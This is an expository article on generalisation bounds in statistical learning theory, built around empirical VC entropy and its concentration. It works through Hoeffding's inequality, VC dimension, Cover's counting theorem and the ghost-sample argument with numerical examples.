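# Empirical VC entropy and data-dependent generalisation bounds for classifiers

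## What problem do generalisation bounds solve?

In statistical learning theory, empirical VC entropy measures how flexible a collection of classifiers is on a particular dataset. It equals the logarithm of the number of distinct ways those classifiers can label the inputs in the dataset. VC stands for Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who worked out the underlying theory in the 1960s. It is mainly used in generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how often a classifier will err on new examples, given how it did on the examples used to choose it.

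In binary classification, an example is an input x, such as an email, together with a label y that is either 0 or 1, such as "not spam" or "spam". A classifier h assigns a label to every possible input. All examples, past and future, are drawn independently from one fixed, unknown probability distribution. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, define two numbers for each classifier. The true risk, R(h), is the probability that h errs on a new example. The empirical risk, R_S(h), is the fraction of the n examples in the training sample S on which h errs. We want to know the true risk but can compute only the empirical risk, so generalisation bounds address the gap between them.

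A learning method chooses a classifier from a restricted set called a hypothesis class, such as all straight-line boundaries in a plane. The most direct way to choose is empirical risk minimisation, which takes the classifier in the class with the fewest errors on the training sample.

### Why low training error is not enough

Suppose the hypothesis class contains every possible classifier and the input determines the correct label. One classifier in the class gives the right label on each of the n training inputs and the wrong label everywhere else. Its empirical risk is 0, so training error alone cannot distinguish it from a perfect classifier. But its true risk is 1 if no single input has positive probability, as Bousquet and colleagues point out.

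That case is contrived, but a milder form of the problem occurs whenever the same data are used to pick the winner and to score it. *Is Learning Feasible?* (Abu-Mostafa, 2012) illustrates this with coins. A fair coin tossed ten times has about a 0.1% chance of coming up heads every time. If 1,000 fair coins are tossed ten times each, the chance that at least one comes up heads every time is more than 60%. Someone who then declares that coin biased has counted its heads correctly but wrongly judges the result as if no other coin had been tossed.

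### From one classifier to N

Start with the easy case, a classifier h that somebody fixed before looking at the sample. Its results on the n examples behave like n tosses of a coin that lands on "error" with probability R(h). Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the chance that the observed error rate falls short of the true one by more than t:

P( R(h) − R_S(h) > t ) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

Younes (2025) gives the full proof, which is short, in *Introduction to Machine Learning*. Let Z be 1 on an example where h errs and 0 otherwise, and add up R(h) − Z over the sample. The gap exceeds t exactly when this sum exceeds nt or, equivalently, when exp(u × sum) exceeds exp(unt) for any fixed positive number u. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds a positive number c with probability at most its mean divided by c. So the gap exceeds t with probability at most the mean of exp(u ×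 sum) divided by exp(unt). Because the examples are independent, that mean is a product of n separate means, and each is at most exp(u²/8) because each term varies over an interval of length 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(nu²/8 − unt). This bound is smallest at u = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²).

Now set the right-hand side equal to delta, the probability of failure that one is willing to allow, and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − delta,

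R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + sqrt( ln(1/delta) / (2n) )

For n = 1,000 and delta = 0.05, the added term is 0.039, so a classifier that errs on 10% of the sample has a true risk of at most about 14%.

None of this holds for a classifier that the learning method chose using S. Each fixed classifier looks much better than it is on a small set of misleading samples, and these sets differ between classifiers. A search for the lowest training error tends to find a classifier for which S is one of the misleading samples. Younes notes that Hoeffding's inequality applies again if one scores the classifier on a second, independent sample. Without a second sample, one needs a uniform convergence bound, which limits the gap for every classifier in the class at once and therefore covers whichever one the method chooses.

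For a class of N classifiers it takes one more line. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). Each classifier has a gap above t with probability at most exp(−2nt²), so the probability that any of the N does is at most N exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to delta gives, with probability at least 1 − delta and for every h in the class,

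R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + sqrt( (ln N + ln(1/delta)) / (2n) )

With N = 1,000, n = 1,000 and delta = 0.05, ln N is 6.91 and ln(1/delta) is 3.00, so the gap is at most 0.070. This bound is about three percentage points higher than the bound for a single classifier fixed in advance. A million classifiers would raise it to 0.092. The bound depends on the number of classifiers only through its logarithm, which is why learning from a modest sample is possible.

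The finite case arises in practice. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) observes that picking the best of several trained models on a validation set is itself learning from a small finite class. Someone who tries 1,000 settings and keeps the one with the best score on 1,000 validation examples should add 7 percentage points to that score's error rate, whereas 3.9 would be enough for a single model. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, makes the same distinction for brain-imaging studies with few patients. A classifier that researchers fit and score on the same patients needs the wider uniform bound rather than the fixed-classifier bound.

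Uniform convergence also justifies empirical risk minimisation. Suppose every classifier's empirical and true risks differ by at most t (bounding the difference in both directions replaces ln(1/delta) with ln(2/delta)). The chosen classifier's true risk is then at most its empirical risk plus t. Its empirical risk is no higher than that of the best classifier in the class, which is at most the best classifier's true risk plus t. The chosen classifier's true risk is therefore within 2t of the lowest in the class, or within 0.146 in the running example. A larger class may contain a better classifier, but it also makes t larger, and the bound expresses both effects in terms of risk.

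### Infinite classes and the growth function

Most classes in use are infinite, such as the class of straight lines in a plane. For these, ln N is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The union bound is loose even for finite classes, because it adds up the failure probabilities as though the classifiers failed on separate samples, whereas two almost identical lines will nearly always succeed or fail together.

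The remedy is to count behaviour on the data. Two classifiers that agree on all the sampled inputs have the same empirical risk, and for that sample they can count as one. However large the class, n inputs admit at most 2^n labelings, so the count is always finite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, defined the growth function G(n) as the largest number of labelings that the class can produce on any sample of size n. (They had the results in draft by July 1966 and announced them in 1968.)

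An interval classifier on a line gives label 1 to every point between two endpoints and 0 to the rest. There are infinitely many such classifiers, but on n distinct points they produce only n(n+1)/2 + 1 different labelings. They produce all four labelings of two points, but only seven of the eight labelings of three points, because no interval contains the outer two points and misses the middle one. For ten points they produce 56 of the 1,024 possible labelings. For a thousand points they produce 500,501 of the 2^1000 possible labelings, a number with 302 digits.

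A class shatters a set of inputs if it can label them in every possible way. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, though the class need not shatter every set of that size. For intervals, d = 2. For straight-line boundaries in a plane, d = 3, since these boundaries shatter any three points not on one line but no set of four. For many simple classes d is close to the number of adjustable parameters, but it can be much larger. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the standard example of sine waves with a single adjustable frequency, which have infinite VC dimension because a fast enough wave can match any labels on suitably placed points.

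The VC dimension is useful because it controls the growth function at every sample size. The Sauer–Shelah bound is

G(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) ≤ (en/d)^d for n ≥ d

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to pick i things out of n. Up to d points the growth function doubles with each new point. Beyond d it grows no faster than a polynomial, and nothing in between is possible.

The reason is that, on any sample, the class produces no more labelings than there are subsets of the sample that it shatters (counting the empty set), a fact Younes credits to Pajor. The proof removes one input x on which the class can give both labels, and splits the class into the classifiers that give x a 0 and those that give it a 1. It assumes that the fact holds for each half on the remaining inputs, then adds up the subsets that each half shatters. A subset that only one half shatters counts once, and a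 subset B that both halves shatter counts twice. In the second case the whole class shatters both B and B with x added, so the total is no more than the number of subsets that the whole class shatters. Since no shattered subset has more than d members, the sum above caps the number of labelings. For example, intervals on three points produce seven labelings and shatter seven subsets, all except the full set.

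### The VC-dimension bound

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that the probability of a gap larger than t, for any classifier in the class, is at most 4 G(2n) exp(−nt²/8), once n is at least 2/t². The sample size appears doubled because the proof compares the training sample with an imagined second sample of the same size. Inserting the Sauer–Shelah bound gives the form found in textbook chapters such as *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*. With probability at least 1 − delta, for every h in the class,

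R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + sqrt( (8d ln(2en/d) + 8 ln(4/delta)) / n )

The bound is distribution-free because it doesn't depend on any property of the distribution. If d is finite, the gap shrinks to zero as n grows, whatever the distribution. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, recall that the converse is also true for binary classifiers, so uniform convergence over all distributions holds only if the VC dimension is finite.

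The figures are less impressive than the theorem. At delta = 0.05 the largest possible gap between the two risks is:

| n | One fixed classifier | 1,000 classifiers | Intervals, VC-dimension bound | Intervals with 32-bit endpoints, finite-class bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.223 | above 1 | 0.487 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.070 | 0.402 | 0.154 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.141 | 0.049 |
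| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.049 | 0.015 |

In the last column, the elementary finite-class bound is smaller than the more sophisticated bound at every sample size shown. It applies because a computer that stores each endpoint in 32 bits can represent at most 2^64 intervals, so the class is finite. The more sophisticated bound uses a smaller count, since intervals produce only about two million labelings on 2,000 points, and the logarithm of that is a third of the logarithm of 2^64. But its constants are larger, with a factor of 8 in the terms under the square root where the finite-class bound has one half. A different proof in the same textbook chapter lowers the more sophisticated bound for n = 1,000 from 0.402 to 0.209. The finite-class bound also has a defect, which is that it depends on the number format. With 64-bit endpoints it rises from 0.154 to 0.214, although the problem is the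 same.

Alon and colleagues give the sharp worst-case result for binary classes, in which the gap is of order sqrt((d + ln(1/delta))/n), with no logarithm of n. A bound that uses no information about the problem except d can improve only the constant, because some distributions produce a gap of this order. A substantially smaller bound requires more information about the problem, and the most accessible source is the sample itself.

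### What "with high probability" covers

The probability in these bounds is over the random draw of the sample. If many laboratories each drew their own n examples from the same distribution and computed the bound at delta = 0.05, the inequality would hold for every classifier in the class in at least 95% of the laboratories. In the rest, it would fail for at least one classifier.

This does not mean that the classifier selected from a particular sample has a 95% chance of satisfying its bound. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) warns that a guarantee made before sampling does not by itself justify an inference about the particular classifier selected afterwards. Suppose that the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to the inputs, so that every classifier has a true risk of 0.5. With N = 1,000 and n = 1,000, at most 5% of samples will produce a classifier with a training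 error of 40%. But whenever one does, the bound wrongly puts that classifier's true risk at 47% or less. The 95% guarantee still holds because it covers all samples, including the many that produce no such classifier.

Cutting delta, the chance that the bound fails, from one in twenty to one in a million widens the gap for 1,000 classifiers only from 0.070 to 0.102. Delta does not include the chance that the assumptions are false. If next year's emails come from a different distribution, or the examples were never independent, the calculation gives no guarantee about the error rate. The guarantee is also lost if an analyst fixes on a class of 1,000 classifiers, dislikes the result and tries another 1,000 on the same sample, because N must count every classifier the analyst would have been prepared to try.

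## What is empirical VC entropy, and how are labelings counted?

The VC-dimension bound uses the growth function, which is the largest number of labelings that a hypothesis class can produce on any sample of size n. Empirical VC entropy instead uses the number of labelings that the class can produce on the sample actually drawn.

Let S be a sample with inputs x1, …, xn. Each classifier h in the class turns these inputs into a string of n labels, h(x1), …, h(xn), such as 0110100111 for ten inputs. Different classifiers often produce the same string. The number of labelings, T(S), is the number of different strings that the class produces, and the empirical VC entropy is its logarithm to base 2:

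H(S) = log2 T(S)

The empirical VC entropy of a class on a sample S is the base-2 logarithm of the number of labelings the class produces on S, so a class that produces 8 labelings has an entropy of 3 bits. *Falsification and future performance* (Balduzzi, 2011) defines it this way. *A sharp concentration inequality with applications* (Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart, 1999) uses sets instead of classifiers but arrives at the same number. Each classifier corresponds to the set of inputs it labels 1, and T(S) is the number of different subsets of S that these sets pick out.

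The class splits into T(S) groups, one for each distinct string of labels, and the classifiers in a group agree on every input in S. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* observes that the sample can guide the choice of a group but not of a classifier within it.

The definition uses the inputs but not their labels, so a hospital could compute T(S) for a set of scans before any doctor had diagnosed them. The drawback is that T(S) is the same whether the labels follow a simple rule or come from coin flips. In a bound that combines T(S) with the empirical risk, only the empirical risk depends on the labels.

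### Names and units

Terms for the labelings and their count vary. Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who introduced the count, called it the index of a class with respect to a sample. Boucheron and colleagues call it the shatter coefficient. Writers on linear classifiers usually call each labeling a dichotomy.

"VC entropy" has two meanings. Boucheron and colleagues use it for log2 T(S) itself, which they call the "random" VC entropy when the sample is random. Balduzzi uses it for the expected value of log2 T(S) over samples, and calls the value for a single sample the "empirical" VC entropy. Balduzzi's usage is clearer, so "VC entropy" below always means the expected value.

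The base of the logarithm varies too. Vapnik and Chervonenkis used base 2, while Balduzzi notes that natural logarithms are standard. Changing the base multiplies the entropy by a constant, since ln T(S) is 0.693 times H(S). A class with 92 labelings has an entropy of 6.52 bits, or 4.52 in natural units. Using the first figure in a formula that requires the second overstates the entropy by 44%. For classifiers with k labels rather than two, Boucheron and colleagues take logarithms to base k, so the maximum entropy is still n.

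### How the entropy depends on the sample

H(S) lies between 0 and n bits, because the number of distinct labelings is at least 1 and at most 2^n. The entropy is 0 when all the classifiers agree on every input in S, and n when the class shatters S. For a finite class of N classifiers, it is also at most log2 N.

Removing one input lowers the entropy by at most 1 bit. Each labeling of the remaining inputs comes from one or two labelings of the full sample, depending on whether the class can give the removed input both labels without changing the other labels. The smaller sample therefore has at least half as many labelings as the full sample, and never more. So swapping one input for another changes H(S) by at most 1 bit.

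Boucheron and colleagues prove something stronger. Remove each input in turn, putting it back before removing the next, and note how far the entropy drops each time. The n drops add up to no more than H(S). Their proof also shows why "entropy" is a fitting name:

1. Choose one of the T(S) labelings at random, all equally likely. The Shannon entropy of the chosen string, which measures its unpredictability in bits, is exactly H(S).
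2. Delete the label of one input. The Shannon entropy of the shortened string is at most the empirical VC entropy of the remaining n − 1 inputs, because a random choice among a fixed number of strings is most unpredictable when all are equally likely.
3. By Han's inequality, a standard result in information theory, (n − 1) times the Shannon entropy of the full string is at most the sum of the n entropies that result from deleting each label in turn.
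4. So (n − 1)H(S) is at most the sum of the n reduced empirical entropies, which rearranges to the claim about the drops.

For intervals on ten distinct points, removing one point cuts the number of labelings from 56 to 46, which lowers the entropy by 0.28 bits. The ten possible drops add up to 2.84 bits, well below the total entropy H(S) of 5.81 bits. For any class, each drop is at most one bit, and every drop is a full bit only when the class shatters the sample. The drops also never add up to more than H(S). These two limits keep H(S) close to its expected value for most samples.

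Finally, every labeling of two combined samples, S and S′, consists of a labeling of S followed by a labeling of S′, so the combined count is at most T(S) × T(S′) and the combined entropy is at most H(S) + H(S′). Equality holds when every pair of labelings can occur together, as with the class of all classifiers when the samples share no points. For most classes, the product is much larger than the combined count. For example, the class of classifiers that give label 1 to every number above some cut-off produces six labelings of five distinct numbers. The product for two such samples is 36, but the class produces only 11 labelings of the combined sample if all ten numbers are distinct.

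### Counting for ten inputs

The cut-off classifiers, or thresholds, are the easiest to count. The cut-off can fall below all ten numbers, in one of the nine gaps between neighbours, or above all ten, so thresholds produce 11 labelings and have an entropy of 3.46 bits. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) use the same example in their lecture notes and warn that such exact calculations are unusual. Intervals produce 56 labelings, one for each of the 55 unbroken runs of neighbouring points and one that gives every point a 0, so their entropy is 5.81 bits. An unrestricted class produces all 1,024 labelings of ten distinct inputs and has an entropy of 10 bits.

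Linear classifiers require more work. A linear classifier through the origin multiplies each of an input's d coordinates by a weight, adds up the results and labels the input by the sign of the total. Its boundary is flat and passes through the origin: a line when d = 2, a plane when d = 3. Suppose the inputs are in general position, which means that any d of them are linearly independent. When d = 3, no plane through the origin then contains three of the inputs. The number of labelings, counting only boundaries that pass through none of the inputs, is

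L(n, d) = 2 × [ C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1) ]

where C(n, i) is again the number of ways to pick i things out of n. With ten inputs in three dimensions, L(10, 3) = 2 × (1 + 9 + 36) = 92, or 6.52 bits.

The formula is named after Thomas Cover, who published it in 1965. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves it by adding one input at a time. When a new input x is added to n inputs, each labeling that the class can produce on those n inputs extends in either one or two ways. It extends in two ways if one of the boundaries producing it passes through x, because tilting that boundary slightly one way labels x as 1 and tilting it the other way labels x as 0, without changing the old labels. If no such boundary passes through x, the labeling extends in only one way.

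So L(n+1, d) equals L(n, d) plus the number of old labelings that a boundary through x can produce. Forcing the boundary through x uses up one dimension. Viewed along the line that joins x to the origin, the old inputs become n points in d − 1 dimensions, and the boundaries become boundaries through the origin in that smaller space. This gives

L(n+1, d) = L(n, d) + L(n, d−1)

A single input always has two labelings, and so does any number of non-zero inputs in one dimension. All the other counts follow from these by addition. In three dimensions, the counts for one to ten inputs are 2, 4, 8, 14, 22, 32, 44, 58, 74 and 92. The class shatters up to three inputs, and for four or more the count is smaller than the corresponding power of two.

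The mathematics is much older than machine learning. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, credited several earlier authors. Cover and Efron, in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, trace the result to Jakob Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Ludwig Schläfli, who extended it to any number of dimensions. Steiner and Schläfli were counting the regions into which planes through the origin divide space. Counting labelings is the same problem because a classifier's d weights are the coordinates of a point. Each input divides the space of weights into a half where the input gets a 1 and a half where it gets a 0. The n inputs cut that space into L(n, d) regions, and all the classifiers in one region produce the same labeling.

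The formula also covers curved boundaries and boundaries that do not pass through the origin, as long as their equations are linear in the adjustable parameters. For a line anywhere in a plane, Cover adds a constant third coordinate, equal to 1, to every point. The line then becomes a plane through the origin in three dimensions, so ten points in a plane, no three on one line, also have 92 labelings. Written this way, the equation of a circle has four parameters, and that of a general conic (an ellipse, parabola or hyperbola) has six.

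The table gives the counts for ten points in general position. The last column is the Sauer–Shelah bound from the previous section, C(n,0) + … + C(n,d), where d is now the VC dimension.

| Class | VC dimension | T(S) | H(S), bits | Sauer–Shelah bound on T(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, label 1 above the cut-off | 1 | 11 | 3.46 | 11 |
| Thresholds, label 1 on either side | 2 | 20 | 4.32 | 56 |
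| Intervals | 2 | 56 | 5.81 | 56 |
| Lines in a plane | 3 | 92 | 6.52 | 176 |
| Circles, label 1 inside or outside | 4 | 260 | 8.02 | 386 |
| Conics, label 1 on either side | 6 | 764 | 9.58 | 848 |
| All classifiers | infinite | 1,024 | 10 | 1,024 |

Intervals and two-sided thresholds both have VC dimension 2, but intervals produce nearly three times as many labelings. A bound that uses only the VC dimension must allow for the larger count.

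Cover also found that a linear class with d weights produces exactly half of all labelings of n = 2d inputs in general position, so its entropy is one bit short of the maximum. With five weights and ten inputs, it produces 512 of the 1,024 labelings. In high dimensions, the fraction produced drops abruptly, from nearly all labelings when n is somewhat below 2d to hardly any when n is somewhat above it.

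### Repeated and aligned inputs

These counts assume distinct inputs. A classifier must give equal inputs equal labels, so repeated inputs do not increase T(S). Suppose ten customers rate a product from 1 to 5 and only four different ratings occur. Thresholds then produce 5 labelings instead of 11, and intervals produce 11 instead of 56. The class of all classifiers produces 16 instead of 1,024, so its entropy falls from 10 bits to 4. If all ten ratings are the same, every class in the table has two labelings and an entropy of 1 bit.

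Linear classifiers produce fewer labelings when the inputs lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than they have coordinates. For example, a shop might record its online sales, in-store sales and total sales for each of ten days. Each day is a point with three coordinates, but the third is the sum of the other two, so all ten points lie in a plane through the origin. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, prove that n points in general position within an s-dimensional subspace have L(n, s) labelings, whatever the number of coordinates. If no two days have the same ratio of online to in-store sales, the shop's data have L(10, 2) = 20 labelings instead of 92, and the entropy drops from 6.52 bits to 4.32. The VC dimension of the class remains 3 because it depends on the labelings the class can produce on the most favourable inputs.

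Häberle and Bölcskei show that any departure from general position, even partial alignment, lowers the number of labelings. For example, if nine of ten points lie in a plane through the origin, in general position there, and the tenth lies outside it, the nine have 18 labelings. The tenth can take either label with each of these, which makes 36.

As *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) points out, however, the count for linear classifiers does not depend on where the points are, provided they are in general position. Ten points in two tight, widely separated clusters have 92 labelings, the same as ten points scattered at random. If the shop's totals contain small random recording errors, the points no longer lie in one plane, and the count returns from 20 to 92 although the classification problem has barely changed. For linear classifiers and continuous measurements,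 T(S) will therefore usually equal the growth function, so computing it from the sample gives no improvement.

### From one sample to all samples

H(S) describes one sample. Theorists also use several quantities that describe samples in general:

- The VC entropy is the expected value of log2 T(S) over random samples of size n.
- The annealed entropy is log2 of the expected value of T(S), with the logarithm taken after averaging instead of before. Boucheron and colleagues borrowed the word "annealed" from statistical physics.
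- The logarithm of the growth function, log2 G(n), is the value of H(S) for the worst sample of size n.
- The VC-dimension bound, d log2(en/d), is an upper limit on log2 G(n) for n ≥ d.

Each quantity in this list is at least as large as the one before it. This follows from Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms), the fact that an average never exceeds the maximum, and the Sauer–Shelah bound, which gives the last step. H(S) varies with the sample, so it can be larger or smaller than the VC entropy and the annealed entropy, but it never exceeds log2 G(n).

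As an example, suppose each input is a digit from 0 to 9, all equally likely, and the class is the intervals. The sample 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3 contains seven different digits, so it has 7 × 8/2 + 1 = 29 labelings.

| Quantity, for intervals on ten random digits | Value in bits | What one must know to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical VC entropy of the sample above | 4.86 | the class and the ten inputs |
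| VC entropy | 4.64 | the class and the distribution of the inputs |
| Annealed entropy | 4.70 | the class and the distribution of the inputs |
| Logarithm of the growth function | 5.81 | the class and its worst sample |
| VC-dimension bound | 7.53 | the VC dimension and n |

The growth function is 56 here because a sample could contain all ten digits, but that happens only about once in 2,800 samples. The VC-dimension bound adds another 1.7 bits purely through approximation. A bound made for one class can be tighter. *A Refinement of Vapnik–Chervonenkis' Theorem* (2026) uses n² as the upper bound for intervals, which gives 100 labelings, or 6.64 bits.

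In a real learning problem nobody knows the distribution of the inputs, so nobody can compute the VC entropy or the annealed entropy exactly. *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds* (McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish, 2011) gives this as the reason for using the growth function, which is an upper limit for every distribution. The paper adds that the VC dimension is itself hard or impossible to derive analytically except in a few special cases, and proposes bounds based on a simulated estimate of it. Computing H(S) requires neither knowledge of the distribution nor a search for the worst sample, although the counting can be slow.

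The annealed entropy is useful mainly in proofs, because the expected count is often easier to handle than the expected logarithm. In the example, it is 0.06 bits above the VC entropy. Boucheron and colleagues prove that it is never more than 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, times the VC entropy, so a theorem for one also holds for the other with a slightly different constant.

The expected quantity came first. In their 1971 paper, Vapnik and Chervonenkis defined the expected value of log2 T(S) as the "entropy of the system of events". Their events are sets of inputs, each equivalent to a classifier that gives label 1 inside the set. They used the logarithm of the count for one sample only as a random quantity to be averaged.

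They also studied the entropy per example, which is the VC entropy divided by n, as the sample grows. This ratio converges to a limit between 0 and 1 because the entropy of two samples together is at most the sum of their separate entropies. Uniform convergence holds exactly when the limit is 0.

The limit can differ between distributions for the same class. The class of all classifiers on the real line has infinite VC dimension, and its growth function is 2^n whatever the distribution. If the inputs come from a continuous distribution, they are almost surely all different, so every sample has an entropy of n bits and the limit is 1. If each input is 0 with probability one half and otherwise comes from a continuous distribution, about half the inputs are repeats, so the limit is one half. If the inputs are the digits 0 to 9, no sample of any size has an entropy above 10 bits, so the limit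 is 0.

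## Why can a count made on the training inputs limit the error on new data?

The finite-class bound depends on ln N, where N is the number of classifiers, but its proof does not hold if T(S) replaces N. The union bound needs N classifiers fixed before the sample is drawn, and the T(S) groups depend on the sample. The classifiers in a group also agree only on S. For example, two intervals that contain the same sample points can end at different places in the gaps between those points, so they have the same empirical risk but can have different true risks.

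Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by replacing the true risk with the error rate on a second sample. The comparison then involves only 2n inputs, a finite set whose labelings can be counted.

### The ghost sample

Let S′ be a second sample of n examples, drawn independently from the same distribution. It is called a "ghost sample" because nobody collects it. Let R_S′(h) be the error rate of h on S′.

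Suppose S is misleading, meaning that some classifier h in the class has R(h) − R_S(h) > t. If we choose such an h using only S, then S′ is independent of that choice, so given S, the number of errors h makes on S′ is binomial with n trials and error probability R(h). The median of a binomial count is within 1 of its mean. So with probability at least one half, R_S′(h) is at least R(h) − 1/n, and the error rate of h is then higher on S′ than on S by more than t − 1/n.

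At least half the time that S is misleading, therefore, the two samples visibly disagree about some classifier:

P( some h has R(h) − R_S(h) > t ) ≤ 2 × P( some h has R_S′(h) − R_S(h) > t − 1/n )

The right-hand side no longer contains the true risk. It costs a factor of 2 and a reduction of 1/n in the gap.

### Dealing the examples again

All 2n examples come independently from one distribution, so every way of dividing them into a training half and a ghost half is equally likely. One can therefore draw the 2n examples first, then shuffle them and put n in each half. Once the examples are drawn, the only randomness left is in the shuffle, which doesn't depend on the unknown distribution.

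Take one classifier and mark the examples on which it errs. The shuffle will usually spread the marks evenly. If a classifier errs on 40 of 200 examples, each half gets about 20 of the errors, and the training half gets 10 or fewer in only about one deal in 3,000. An inequality that Robert Serfling proved in 1974, a version of Hoeffding's for draws without replacement, covers the general case. The error rate in the ghost half exceeds the rate in the training half by t − 1/n or more with probability at most

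exp( −(nt − 1)² / (n + 1) )

as long as nt is at least 1. For the 200 examples this guarantees a chance of at most 1 in 52, so it is a cautious figure.

Two classifiers that give the same labels to all 2n inputs err on the same examples, whatever the correct labels are, so they produce the same gap in every deal. The union bound therefore has to cover only one case for each labeling that the class produces on the 2n inputs. The number of these labelings, T(S, S′), does not change when the inputs are shuffled. The union bound is valid here, though it was not on S alone, because the labelings are fixed before the deal. The chance that at least one classifier in the class shows the gap is thus at most T(S, S′) times the expression above. Averaging over the draw of the 2n examples replaces T(S, S′) with its expected value.

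Putting the pieces together gives 2 E[T(S, S′)] exp(−(nt − 1)²/(n + 1)). For gaps t up to 0.3, replacing the 2 by a 4 more than pays for the stray 1s in the exponent, which leaves the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality:

P( some h has R(h) − R_S(h) > t ) ≤ 4 E[T(S, S′)] exp(−nt²)

Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, quote it in this form for every t.

The exponent −nt²/8 in the first section comes from a simpler form of the same argument. This form allows the ghost error rate to fall short of the true risk by up to t/2, and the shortfall stays within that limit with probability at least one half when n is at least 2/t². Instead of shuffling all 2n examples, it pairs each training example with a ghost example and uses a coin toss to decide whether to swap them. Each simplification weakens the exponent, and together they make the bound on the gap larger by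 a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

Setting the right-hand side equal to delta gives, with probability at least 1 − delta and for every h in the class,

R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + sqrt( (ln E[T(S, S′)] + ln(4/delta)) / n )

An analyst cannot compute this quantity from a sample of n inputs, because it contains an expected value over an unknown distribution and counts labelings of 2n inputs. Bounding the count by the growth function removes both difficulties, but it assumes the worst possible sample. Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart showed how to use the observed count T(S) instead.

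### From 2n inputs to n

The ghost inputs are the easier difficulty. As the previous section showed, T(S, S′) is at most T(S) × T(S′). The samples are independent and have the same distribution, so the expected value of the product is the square of the expected value of T(S). Taking logarithms,

ln E[T(S, S′)] ≤ 2 ln E[T(S)]

The last step is to compare the expected count with the count on one sample. One sample is usually poor evidence about an average, because a few rare samples with enormous counts could dominate that average. This can't happen with the count of labelings, because of how the entropy changes when an input is removed.

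### Self-bounding functions

A function of a sample is self-bounding if it is never negative, if removing one input lowers it by between 0 and 1, and if the n possible drops add up to no more than its value on the full sample. H(S) has all three properties. The third follows from Han's inequality, as shown in the previous section.

That inequality has a short proof. The Shannon entropy of a string of n labels equals the entropy of the string without label i, plus the uncertainty about label i given all the others. Knowing fewer labels never reduces uncertainty, so this second term is at most the uncertainty about label i given only the labels before it. Summed over all n labels, the uncertainties given the earlier labels equal the entropy of the full string, so n times the full entropy is at most the sum of the entropies of the n shortened strings plus the full entropy. Subtracting the full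 entropy from both sides gives Han's inequality, which says that n − 1 times the full entropy is at most the sum of the entropies of the shortened strings.

Boucheron and colleagues proved that every self-bounding function of independent inputs stays close to its mean. Let v be the expected value of H(S), the VC entropy. For every s > 0,

P( H(S) ≤ v − s ) ≤ exp( −s² / (2v) )

P( H(S) ≥ v + s ) ≤ exp( −s² / (2v + 2s/3) )

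Massart (2000), in *Some applications of concentration inequalities to statistics*, sets out the argument, which runs as follows.

1. As in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, the aim is to bound the mean of exp(u(H(S) − v)) for any number u and then to apply Markov's inequality.
2. A version of Han's inequality for general distributions limits how unevenly the quantity exp(uH(S)) can be spread over samples. The limit is a sum of n terms, one for each input, and the term for input i depends on the drop d_i that follows its removal. It is the mean of exp(uH(S)) × f(−u d_i), where f(z) = exp(z) − z − 1.
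3. The function f is convex and equals 0 at 0, and each drop lies between 0 and 1. So f(−u d_i) is at most d_i × f(−u).
4. The drops add up to at most H(S), so the whole sum is at most f(−u) times the mean of H(S) exp(uH(S)).
5. This is a differential inequality for the logarithm of the mean in step 1, with u as the variable. Solving it gives ln E[exp(u(H(S) − v))] ≤ v × (exp(u) − u − 1).

A Poisson variable with mean v, the standard model for a count of rare events, gives exactly the right-hand side in step 5. So H(S) deviates from its mean no more, by this measure, than a Poisson count would. For negative u, the expression in brackets is at most u²/2, so Markov's inequality with u = −s/v gives the lower-tail bound.

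As Massart remarks, Han's inequality is used both to show that H(S) is self-bounding and to prove that self-bounding functions stay near their means.

If v is 50 bits and n is 1,000, the self-bounding inequality shows that the chance that H(S) is 25 bits or less is at most exp(−6.25), or 0.2%. McDiarmid's inequality, the usual tool for such problems, uses only the fact that replacing one input changes H(S) by at most 1 bit. Its bound is exp(−2s²/n), which is 29% here and 88% for n = 10,000. The self-bounding version depends on the entropy instead of n, and for many classes the entropy grows far more slowly than the sample.

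The Poisson comparison also cannot be improved in general. Boucheron and colleagues describe a distribution in which nearly all inputs are the same and new ones appear rarely. The size of the largest shattered subset of the sample, another self-bounding function, is then approximately a Poisson variable. *Concentration inequalities using the entropy method* (Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart, 2003) shows that the same tail bounds apply to Rademacher averages, which measure how well a class can match random signs.

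In particular problems the entropy can vary much less than this. Fan (2017) notes in *Gaussian martingale inequality applies to random functions and maxima of empirical processes* that the variance of H(S) is at most v. For intervals on ten random digits, the example in the previous section, the VC entropy is 4.64 bits but the variance is only 0.16, a standard deviation of 0.4 bits. Fan proves another tail bound, exp(−s²/(2 Var(H) + 1.89 s √n)), which takes advantage of a small variance. It is sharper for small deviations, but the generalisation bound requires ruling out a fall of at least half the mean, and for falls that large Fan's bound is weaker at every sample size from 5 upwards.

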